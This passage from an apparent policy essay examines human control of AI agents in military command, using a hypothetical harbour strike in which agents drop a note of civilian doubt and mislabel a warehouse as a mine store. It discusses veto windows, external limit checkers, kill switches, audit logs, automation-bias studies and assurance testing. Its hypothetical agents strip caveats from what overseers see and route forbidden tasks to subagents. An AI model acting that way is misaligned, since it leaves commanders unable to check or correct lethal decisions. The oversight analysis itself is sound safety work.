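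Requiring a reviewer's approval gives people control only over what the reviewer can judge. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if the evidence is wrong or the consequences have already begun, and that reviewers need an independent basis for judgement. A screen that reads "Warehouse 4: mine store" shows an officer only the agents' conclusion. With the analyst's original report, the officer could check that conclusion, provided they read the report and don't simply trust the machine.

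### A period for a veto

An agent can instead announce a step and carry it out unless a supervisor cancels it within a set time, which is known as having a person "on the loop". This saves staff time because nobody has to respond to acceptable steps, but a step also goes ahead if the supervisor has not finished reviewing it when the time runs out.

Suppose reviews take 60 seconds on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are very long. The share that finishes within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), so 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, would finish within a 30-second window.

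| Length of window | Reviews finished in time | Steps that go ahead before the review ends |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 39% | 61% |
| 1 minute | 63% | 37% |
| 2 minutes | 86% | 14% |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 1% |

The 39% is probably optimistic. If every review takes at least 20 seconds, because the officer has to read the proposal, and the average stays at 60 seconds, 22% finish within 30 seconds. Faulty proposals may also take longer than sound ones, since the officer has to work out what is wrong. And if two proposals arrive together, the clock on the second runs while the officer reviews the first. Under the original assumptions, both reviews finish within 30 seconds 9% of the time.

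A "hold" button that stops the countdown would help, because an officer can become suspicious in five seconds but need ten minutes to investigate. Once the officer presses it, the agent must wait for approval, so only doubtful cases require approval. If the officer doesn't respond, it may be because they agree, have left the desk or never received the message because of jamming. The countdown should therefore start only when the officer's console confirms that the proposal is on screen.

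A veto period suits reversible steps, such as sending a drone to another road. It would have been a poor choice for Warehouse 4 because the watch officer, believing that the battery had already looked at the building, had no reason to use the veto.

### Limits enforced outside the model

A mission envelope fixes in advance where, when and against what an agent may act, and with which tools. If the envelope exists only as text in the model's instructions, the model may misread it or leave it out of a message to a subagent, as happened to the relief ships. A separate program can enforce it more reliably. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that run when the model's output is turned into a tool call and block any call that breaks a rule. *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, network security guidance from the US National Security Agency, divides similar work between two components. An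 enforcement point receives access requests, a decision point checks them against the policy, and the enforcement point rejects those that fail.

In the strait, the checker would store the ten-kilometre limit on strikes, the reserve of twenty missiles and the list of protected sites. If an agent tried to order a strike on a target eleven kilometres inland, the checker would compare the coordinates with the limit and block the order, even if no officer was awake. Most of the work comes earlier, when operators and lawyers have to agree on rules precise enough for a program to apply, and they have to revisit those rules whenever the campaign changes. In some designs, engineers also verify the policy mathematically before deployment, so that each action needs only a quick comparison.

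The agent still has discretion inside the envelope. In an example from Richard and colleagues, an agent moves a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack, takes away the unit screening it. A rule that lets the agent reassign units permits both. Someone could add an exception for screening units, but only after thinking of the problem.

"Keep the harbour usable" is also too vague for a checker. "No strike within 100 metres of the crane" would work, and would have blocked the attack on the warehouse, but the checker would need the crane's true position. The limits would also have to bind subagents, or an agent could pass a forbidden task to a subagent that still has the tool.

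Makers of automated cars set similar limits on road type, speed and weather. Richard and colleagues warn that military operations are harder to describe in advance, and that an enemy will try to create conditions the description doesn't cover.

### When the agent must ask

Having a human approve every step is too slow, so many systems let the agent run and consult a human only under certain conditions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers. According to *Agent-Native Applications*, the request for human input can come from a preset rule, from the agent itself when it is uncertain, or from the orchestrator when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

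Preset rules have the advantage of not relying on the model to recognise its own doubt. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow with several such rules. If a choice with serious consequences is unresolved, the agent must ask about it before starting any work that depends on the answer. It must also review its results before reporting if it has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. These thresholds are adjustable. The agent does the review itself, so it may correct or qualify its answer without involving a person.

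Davidovic counts the ability to decide when to seek human input among the features that shift initiative from people to agents. If an agent makes that decision, an officer hears only about the doubts the agent has recognised. In the harbour, the battery's agent had nothing to ask about because the operational agent had deleted the words "civilian use unconfirmed". A more useful rule would prevent any agent from removing a mark of doubt without a named person's consent. If fifteen of the forty reports carried such a mark and each took three minutes to settle, the rule would take up 45 minutes of an analyst's time. It would still miss any doubt that the analyst never wrote down.

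### Withdrawing authority

A commander also needs to be able to withdraw a permission. The usual proposal is an off switch, sometimes with a command to reverse what the software has done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that either will always work for agents, since they may act faster than people can follow, interact with subagents and take actions nobody can reverse.

Project Griffin is a US Army effort to build agents that defend its networks. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports that the Army has asked for a "master kill switch" that stops pending automated actions within seconds and an "undo" function that reverses commands. The undo function suits network defense, where an administrator can lift a mistaken firewall block. A battery can't recall a rocket, so for strikes only the kill switch is useful, and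 only before launch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as drafts and dry runs, where the task allows them.

Stopping an agent can do harm. Suppose it is replacing a convoy's escorts, and an officer switches it off after it has released one destroyer but before it has ordered another to take over. The convoy sails on with too little protection. A safe fallback might be to finish the replacement or to return to the last plan a person approved. The designers have to choose between these fallbacks for each kind of task, and the headquarters has to keep enough trained people to carry out the chosen one by hand.

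Permissions that expire limit how long an agent can keep using its authority after losing contact with headquarters. The battery's agent might have authority to redirect drones for six hours, after which an officer must renew it. If jamming cuts off higher headquarters, the permission expires without anyone having to revoke it. But a unit isolated for a long time loses its agent's help when it may need it most, unless the local officer is authorized to renew the permission. Tasks the agent has passed to subagents need the same expiry time.

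### Records

A record can show how a bad strike came about, though it can't stop one. In the warehouse case, it would have to contain the original order, every message between the agents, the sources they consulted, the options they discarded and what the officer had on screen when deciding. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a continuous archive of this kind that includes both the operators' inputs and the system's decisions.

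Records of how officers respond to recommendations also show whether they really control the system. Richard and colleagues argue that a system in effect takes over the decision when people approve almost everything it recommends, and they want armed forces to record how often officers say no and why. A rejection rate of zero may mean that officers have stopped checking or that the recommendations are good, so a commander can use it to decide where to investigate.

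Storing logs costs little compared with employing the people needed to read them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that a record needs a forum, meaning someone with the authority to question what happened and order a correction. Even a complete log shows only what each model received and sent, so reviewers have to infer why it made its choice.

### How much to delegate at each level

The table below illustrates one way to combine the six means in the strait campaign. It is not taken from any armed force's rules.

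| Function and example | Echelon | Consequence of an error | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor tasking: send a drone to another stretch of the coast road | Tactical | A gap in coverage for some minutes | Agent acts within its envelope, and staff check a sample of the log |
| Sensor tasking: fly a drone along a neutral country's border | Tactical unit, strategic effect | A diplomatic incident | Theatre headquarters approves |
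| Resupply: move fuel between depots | Operational | Delay and waste | Agent acts unless an officer objects within 30 minutes |
| Force reallocation: take a destroyer from the port | Operational | The port lies exposed for hours | The commander over both port and convoys approves |
| Strike nomination: put Warehouse 4 on the target list | Tactical and operational | Deaths | Agent gathers evidence, an officer who has the source reports approves the entry, and a commander decides separately on the strike |
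| Act that could widen the war: strike beyond the ten-kilometre limit | Strategic | A larger war | Agent supplies evidence and options, and political leaders decide |

The right degree of human control differs between levels of command, partly because the number of decisions differs. A theatre agent might make five proposals a day, and at half an hour each a staff can review them all in two and a half hours. For an agent that redirects drones 2,000 times a day, reviews of one minute each would take more than 33 hours of work a day. Reviewing every proposal is feasible at the strategic level, and worth the delay because errors there are rarer but more serious. Tactical errors happen faster and more often, so commanders have to rely on limits set beforehand and on reviewing a sample of decisions. A ship's captain with seconds to stop a missile may also have to decide in advance, by fixing the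 conditions under which the defences may fire.

The number of decisions an agent makes also affects how soon commanders can give it more freedom. If it makes *n* similar and independent decisions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 0.15% after 2,000 drone movements but 14% after twenty theatre proposals, which is far too high for decisions that could start a wider war. A good record can therefore justify loosening control over routine tactical tasks within days, but a theatre agent might not make enough decisions in a whole campaign to build one up.

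Where an action's possible consequences and its level of command call for different degrees of human control, the consequences should decide. The two drone flights in the table use the same tool and might involve the same crew, but only one could draw a neutral country into the war.

### Task Force Lexington

US Army Cyber Command provides the best-documented public example of widening agents' freedom step by step. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for its own staff and missions. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) describes a team of eight to ten soldiers and civilians under a lieutenant colonel, which created and trained agents in about 45 days. By August the command had 17 groups of agents, which it calls "agentic mission elements", searching the Pentagon's network for threats.

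Each of Army Cyber Command's agents has the work role of a human specialist, such as a data engineer or an exploitation analyst. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) covers a conference at which the command's head, Lieutenant General Eubank, said that an agent receives a job qualification record and is trained to the same standard as a person. It then goes on a mission with a human watching. If it makes a mistake, it is retrained. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, which relays a DefenseScoop report, adds that the agents first operate in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and begin with the limited permissions of a basic operator.

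A governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Staff also meet every day to set the limits. In August, Eubank said humans were still responsible for all the risk.

Eubank described a human in the loop in October, but the arrangement may be looser than that phrase suggests. MeriTalk (2026) reported that each team of agents checks in daily with a human team that reviews its work. With only a daily check, people review the work after the fact rather than approving important steps as they come up. Eubank had described people as both "in and on the loop" in August, and his public remarks don't specify which steps wait for approval. He also said that no agent had strayed so far, but without a count of tasks or a definition of straying, outsiders can't tell how much that proves.

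The Army's Project Griffin would let software respond to intrusions. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for pilots worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The planned responses range from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities, and administrators can adjust the confidence thresholds that determine how far the software may go. Brian Hermann, programme executive for cyber at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, said in June that people would at first approve the response rules an AI writes and later let some take effect immediately. He warned in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine Defense Work* that an adversary might poison the AI and so corrupt the response.

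How much freedom agents have may also vary with the threat. An exercise with technology executives about a cyber war in the Pacific prompted Eubank to ask his staff for a "risk acceptance continuum". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* that conflict might call for a different appetite for risk than peacetime. Accepting more risk in conflict is reasonable for blocking intruders, where delay lets the attack spread, but for strikes it would loosen control when a mistake could do the most damage.

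The Army's method suits cyber defence better than battle management. Similar intrusions recur, and defenders can build a test copy of a network that the Army owns. They can usually lift a mistaken block, and they often learn soon whether a file was malicious. A headquarters can't rehearse the same campaign a thousand times, and it may never learn what was in Warehouse 4. The method therefore carries over better to sensor tasking and resupply than to strike nomination. The command's agents for attacking other networks are closer to strike nomination.

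### SYNTHComm and Scale AI's authority models

Annett and Giordano, at the National Defense University, have developed the Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm) model over several essays. Their 2025 version gives software more latitude in sorting intelligence but requires immediate human approval to designate or engage a target. They accept that this causes delay, but argue that people use the time to weigh proportionality and the risk to civilians. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) sets out five levels of autonomy, with mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds for escalation and more human involvement as the risk rises.

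Their *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense a month later, has a different emphasis. It calls reliance on a final human approval "as obvious as it is wrong", because by then the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. They want engineers to build the commander's intent into the software so that it can shape every step before that approval.

They express this with a frequency spectrum. *A*(*f*) describes the agent's behaviour, with slow-changing elements such as the commander's intent at low frequencies and quick reactions at high ones. A weighting function *W*(*f*) sets how much each element counts, and applying it to *A*(*f*) gives *S*(*f*), the resulting behaviour. On the simplest reading, *S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*), much as an equaliser leaves the bass alone and turns down the treble. If the harbour's purpose has a weight of 1 and rapid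 retargeting a weight of 0.3, the agent will be slower to abandon that purpose for a new target.

For Warehouse 4, this addresses the first of the two losses. The battery's agent would still take the relief ships into account when it chose a target, and a strike that brought down the only crane would score badly. But encoding intent would not restore the doubt about the cooperative, because that doubt concerned one particular building. A low weight makes a bad act less likely but does not forbid it, so the force would still need a hard limit around the crane. Annett and Giordano do not explain in the article how to measure the frequencies in a language model's decisions or how a commander would set *W*, and they report no trial.

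Their model also gives conflicting guidance for a crisis that is both fast-moving and high-risk, as a confrontation in the strait could be. The article's diagram shifts influence from supervision to the machine as conditions change faster, while *Losing the Loop* recommends deeper human involvement when the risk is high.

Scale AI is a supplier and gains if commanders delegate more to agents. Its paper *Agentic Warfare* proposes that the Pentagon replace general talk of people "in" or "on" the loop with three authority models, "advise, recommend, orchestrate", applied according to the function, the level of command and the consequences. The paper doesn't define the models, but presumably an agent that advises supplies information, one that recommends proposes an action, and one that orchestrates assigns tasks itself. Under the proposal, machines could take on more of the support for planning,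 surveillance, logistics and battle management sooner, while lethal, politically sensitive or escalatory functions would need more human judgement and legal assurance. Scale AI also wants narrower tools and clear fallback modes for units with poor connections, and exercises that expose the agents to jamming and deception.

A strike on the warehouse would fall into the stricter category, so an officer would have to examine it closely. But the mistake happened earlier, when agents combined reports and shortened a list, and Scale AI puts that sort of work among the functions to hand over first. Battle management belongs in both categories because it includes matching weapons to targets. A better rule would set the authority for each step according to how its result will be used. An agent could then shorten a weather summary freely, but would need an officer's approval to shorten an entry on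 a strike list.

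## Why human approval can fail to control the outcome

Most ways of controlling an agent depend at some point on a person approving or rejecting what it proposes. That person may have too little time to check a proposal, or may have enough time but trust the agents too much to check. An officer may also study everything on the screen and still approve a bad strike because an agent has left something out, such as the food cooperative in Warehouse 4. These problems need different remedies. For example, a second officer on the shift would leave more time for checking but wouldn't restore the missing information about the cooperative.

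### Too little time

Suppose the agents at the operational headquarters make 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and one officer has to approve or reject each one. That leaves 96 seconds per recommendation. A real check means opening the reports and video attached to the recommendation. If that takes three minutes, the officer can check at most 160 of the 300, even without a break.

If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the shift contains 15 errors. A 96-second review that catches 40% of them stops six and lets nine through. The officer could instead check 160 recommendations fully and approve the other 140 unread. If a full check catches 80% of errors, 8.6 still get through on average, which is hardly better. The table compares these two choices with other arrangements, using the same invented rates.

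| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|
| One officer spends 96 seconds on each of 300 | 6 | 9 |
| One officer checks 160 in full and approves 140 unread | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Two officers divide the 300 and check all in full | 12 | 3 |
| Two officers each spend 96 seconds on all 300 | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| One officer checks the 160 riskiest, which contain 80% of the errors | 9.6 | 5.4 |
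| The same, but the 160 contain only 30% of the errors | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| The agents make only 160 recommendations | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Dividing the 300 recommendations between two officers works better than any other arrangement that keeps them all. Having both officers glance at and sign every recommendation takes the same number of hours but catches fewer errors. The estimate for double signing may also be optimistic, because it assumes that the officers judge independently, and an officer who sees a colleague's approval may check less carefully.

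Slowing the agents down leaves the fewest errors, but it also means the headquarters gets 140 fewer recommendations a shift, of which about 133 would have been sound. In air defence, losing those recommendations could be worse than the errors. For a list of buildings to bomb, a delay will often do less harm than a mistake.

Sorting by risk helps only if the sorting finds the errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) derived such a policy from an online fact-checking experiment. They found it best to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's full prediction. But the entry for Warehouse 4 had lost its mark of doubt, so a program that sorted by confidence would have put it among the safe cases. If many errors are like this one, sorting does worse than picking 160 recommendations at random.

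A headquarters may not be able to choose how fast its officers have to work. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, the number of items each officer has to monitor depends on how fast the software produces them, not on how many officers are available. Officers therefore have the least time for each item when the fighting is heaviest. Richard and colleagues also cite studies of people supervising remote vehicles, in which the time available often predicted successful intervention better than experience alone.

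In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, had marked thousands of men as suspected militants. The report cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. At that speed one person could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently.

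*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the initial reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, it says that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The paper makes this point in a footnote and presents no evidence of its own. Records showing how long each review took would help settle the dispute. The two accounts also differ on where the decisive failure occurred, if there was one. In the initial reports, approvers had no time to judge. In the later account, commanders had already made the main judgement when they set the confidence threshold, and a slower approver applying it would have approved many of the same targets.

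### Too much trust, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It can lead a person to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively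 tested, and whether it was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. But about half of the advice was right, so a change of answer was often an improvement. The rate also differed by skill at the task. It was 18% among people who got every practice round right and more than 25% among those who got none right.

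Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model estimated the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, so they took account of evidence about its reliability.

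The paper suggests that military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of their practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart, and AI changed rapidly in that time. A cadet answering a twelve-minute survey for course credit is also under much less strain than a watch officer seven hours into a shift.

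The study also reports high distrust, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high, because the study counts people as rejecting advice if they didn't change their answer, and in many trials the cadets would already have answered correctly. The study appears to include those trials, since its total of 516 for cadets is close to the 524 expected if it counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9).

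The fact-checking experiment is clearer evidence of too little trust. Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's predictions less weight than they deserved, mainly because they overrated their own judgement rather than underrated the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. An officer might therefore discount good advice in cases they have thought about and approve with little scrutiny those that look settled.

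*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger deference in a simulated drone attack. In the first experiment, 135 people watched eight images flash past for 650 milliseconds each, marked with the symbol of an enemy or an ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, without the participants knowing.

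When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed the same share of answers at random, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they still used some of what they had seen. Those who kept their first answer reported less confidence in it afterwards.

If two equally accurate observers disagree about a yes-or-no question and neither has further evidence, each is equally likely to be right, so changing one's mind about half the time is not unreasonable. The participants had no reason to think the robot was less accurate than they were, and the experiment never told them whether they or the robot had been right. An officer who doesn't know how often an agent has been wrong is in a similar position. The 58.3% can't serve as an estimate for a headquarters, because the task was deliberately confusing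 and did not model real targeting.

People may defer to human advisers as readily as to robots. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians, with five options. The advisers first recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, and 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the advisers then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choice just because they were asked again. With only 21 cadets in the human group, it could also have missed a moderate difference between the advisers.

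In combat, deference to software has contributed to deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They say an error in an automated aid set off a cascade of human and machine failures, and that the established practice of favouring automatic settings contributed to it.

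The Patriot crews therefore relied on the machine partly for organisational reasons. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may call for soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Senior commanders would then be the source of the problem, and training individual operators to be sceptical would not remove it.

Kahn and colleagues also give an example of too little trust. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. But the Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had shown the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending, which looks more like misreading a display than distrusting it.

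Making an agent more accurate may weaken the human check. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose the error rate at the headquarters drops from 5% to 1%, and the officer, now seeing only three errors per shift, catches 10% of them instead of 40%. Fewer errors get through, 2.7 per shift instead of nine, but the officer's approval now stops only one error every three or four shifts.

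Showing more explanation on the screen may not help. Richard and colleagues cite findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, especially when they are hard to follow or only make an answer sound more plausible.

### What the agent leaves out

In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants saw the pictures themselves and answered before receiving any advice. An officer reviewing a strike option usually has not made an independent judgment first, and sees mainly what agents have selected. The experiments may therefore understate how much agents can influence an approval.

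Officers can't catch an error by careful review if the material they review shows no sign of it. Suppose that nine of the 15 errors in the 300-recommendation shift leave some trace in the attached material, such as an old date beside a civilian estimate, and the other six come from something an agent left out. Two officers who check everything in full and catch 80% of the visible errors would stop 7.2 and approve 7.8, compared with three approved in the earlier calculation. Even ten officers with unlimited time could catch only nine unless they looked beyond what the agents attached.

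In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano argue that ranking, framing and narrowing information constrains a person's judgement even when that person keeps the authority to decide. They also warn that the data systems that informed a decision may later supply the evidence of its effects. In the harbour, an agent that had labelled the warehouse a mine store could record "mine store destroyed" after the strike. The commander would then see a success, and nobody would have a reason to ask about the cooperative.

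Researchers disagree about where the main danger lies. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* attributes the real risks to how people use machines and sometimes over-rely on them. On that view, better training and screens should help a great deal. Davidovic's April 2026 paper on agents in the kill chain makes an argument that would apply even to an unbiased officer with plenty of time.

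### Davidovic's argument

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policymakers want human judgement in the kill chain for several reasons, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions.
2. For any of these purposes, human judgement must at least form a key part of an ordinary explanation of why an outcome occurred. It is not enough that the strike wouldn't have happened without a person's consent.
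3. The explanation for hitting one target rather than another lies largely in how somebody gathered, combined and interpreted the data.
4. When an agent built on a language model does that work, its initiative, interpretation, goal-setting and memory move the decisive judgements from people to the agent.
5. Human approval at the end therefore no longer explains the outcome in the way that policy requires.

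The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Davidovic says that the four features displace people's "normative and epistemic authority", by which she means the power to make morally and legally important choices, and the right and duty to form the beliefs behind them. The table applies each feature to the harbour.

| Feature | Judgement that moves to the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Whether the evidence is sufficient and when to ask a person | The battery's agent proposes a strike without requesting another look at the warehouse |
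| Interpretation | What a report or a rule means | "Civilian use unconfirmed" becomes "mine store" |
| Goal-setting | Which smaller tasks serve the commander's purpose | "Keep the harbour usable" becomes a search for mine stores |
| Memory | Which past events affect the present decision | An agent accepts weaker evidence because similar crates held mines last week |

An agent's memory also makes its mistakes harder to recognise. The agent may treat two warehouses differently, even though they look identical to an officer, because it has connected one of them with an earlier event. Davidovic notes that an observer then can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made an error.

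She considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgement before deployment, when they design and test the agent, and that international discussions increasingly accept this as a form of human control. She agrees that people need not decide every step. But the agent sets its own subgoals and changes its plans as circumstances and its memory change, so she thinks neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can adequately explain a particular strike.

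A critic might instead propose that people supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic accepts that true oversight would satisfy at least some people who insist on human judgement. She doubts it is possible, because an agent makes too many small decisions for a person to follow. People would need another AI tool to watch the first, and it too would have to interpret events. The human supervisors would then be judging whether the software performed as expected rather than whether the warehouse held mines. She leaves open whether such layered supervision could be sufficient.

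Davidovic uses an example to answer the remaining objection, that an officer still makes the final choice. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect resembles someone seen near a murder and owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers, but an innocent person is charged mainly because of the evidence the police officer chose to share. The watch officer who approves the strike on Warehouse 4 is in the same position as the prosecutor.

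Davidovic sees two ways forward. One is to ban agents built on language models from data fusion and battle management in lethal operations. She considers a ban unrealistic because armed forces and companies are already adopting such agents, but she thinks it is still worth asking whether a ban would be right in principle. The other is to stop treating human judgement as the central safeguard where it can't be effective. Armed forces would then need new ways to test agents and the people who work with them, and some controls that no language model interprets. They would also need to limit how far removed human judgement can be from the outcome, with the limit depending on the purpose that judgement serves. Otherwise, she argues, a final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" and distracts from measures that could work.

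### Human staffs filter too

Human staffs also choose what a commander sees, and the filter in Davidovic's own example is a human police officer. If filtering alone made an approval meaningless, most decisions in a large headquarters would have lacked human control long before computers.

She could reply that in the police case, the police officer's judgement explains the wrongful charge, even though the prosecutor's doesn't. When an agent drops the alibi, there may be no such human judgement to find. This reply saves the argument but changes its target. The approver's signature may mean equally little in both cases, and the difference is that an agent removes the human judgement earlier in the chain.

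How much that loss matters depends on the reason for wanting human judgement. An agent is a poor substitute for a staff officer if the aim is to have someone who can answer for the omission. If the aim is to prevent deaths, the better choice is whichever omits vital doubts less often. For example, if human staffs omitted a vital doubt from ten of every hundred reports and agents from only four, the agents would cause fewer mistaken strikes, even though they fail Davidovic's test of explanation and the human staffs pass it. Nobody has published such a comparison for officers approving real or realistic strikes, so it would be wrong to assume that either humans or agents do better.

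Her conclusion is also too sweeping when applied to decisions people make in advance. If a commander forbids strikes within 100 metres of the crane and a checking program enforces the rule, the commander's judgement explains why the crane is still standing. In the Lavender dispute, a threshold that commanders set would explain much about who became a target. Such decisions account well for the limits on what an agent may do, but they explain less about why it chose Warehouse 4 from all the buildings the rules allowed, so her objection still applies to that choice.

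Davidovic is probably right that nobody can supervise thousands of small decisions about sensor data as an agent makes them. A theatre staff that receives only a few proposals a day could reconstruct how the agents arrived at each one. But if the officers opened only the attached documents, they would still see only what the agents had selected. They would also have to search the original reports or speak to the people who wrote them. For Warehouse 4, a single call to the analyst would have brought back the question about the food cooperative.

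## What testing can and cannot establish

If the people who approve a strike can't see what an agent has left out, somebody has to find out beforehand how often it leaves things out. A test can measure that rate for one agent under stated conditions. It is harder to show that the rate will be the same at the harbour several weeks later, after a software update.

### An assurance case for one claim

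An assurance case sets out the grounds for trusting a system. It consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim about the system in use.

The claim about the subagent that shortened the report on Warehouse 4 might be that it loses a recorded doubt about civilian use less than 1% of the time. Testers give it 300 reports that each contain such a doubt, and it keeps the doubt in all of them. By the formula used earlier for agents' track records, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1%, at 95% confidence, which fits the claim.

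The argument is the reason for expecting those 300 reports to predict what will happen in the strait. It holds only if the test reports resemble the ones from the coast, the headquarters uses the same model and instructions, and the 300 results are independent of one another. If testers fed in the reports one at a time but the headquarters wants forty on a page, the 300 successes are much weaker evidence. Richard and colleagues are most concerned about cases like this, where the claim and the evidence both look sound but nobody has examined the link between them.

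They also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system, which usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation. If fifteen reports a day express a doubt, a system that fails to pass on 1% of those doubts would lose about one a week, and a test can't show whether that loss is acceptable.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies. They extracted 240 testing practices, covering eight subjects (such as security, safety and human-machine teaming) and three stages in a system's life. They asked what each method assumes about the system being tested.

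They then compared the answers with seven properties of agents. An agent can keep memories between sessions, change its priorities, gain new tools after certification, devise actions that nobody listed, choose its own sources and delegate work to other agents. Its behaviour also varies more as the number of steps grows. These properties weaken all eight of the assumptions that the researchers identified:

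| Group | What established tests assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | It devises new actions while running |
| Specification | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources |
| Specification | Connected tools and platforms stay as certified | It can gain tools and subagents later |
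| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities |
| Composition | Tested parts predict the whole | Agents receive text from other agents that no tester supplied |
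| Supervision | A person can follow the system and step in | It adapts, delegates and may work too fast to follow |

**Specification.** Testers can't try everything, so they group situations that a system should handle alike and test one from each group. In one of the paper's command scenarios, an agent maintains the common operating picture for a group of warships and decides which sensors to query. Testers may want to know how much jamming degrades the picture, but the agent turns to different sources under jamming, so a worse picture may come from the jamming, the agent's choices or both. The agent also tries to fill only the gaps it has noticed, so it partly judges for itself whether its picture is complete.

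An agent may also take an unsafe step and still produce a good final picture. Testers therefore have to assess the whole sequence of searches, tool calls and messages, which the paper calls a trajectory.

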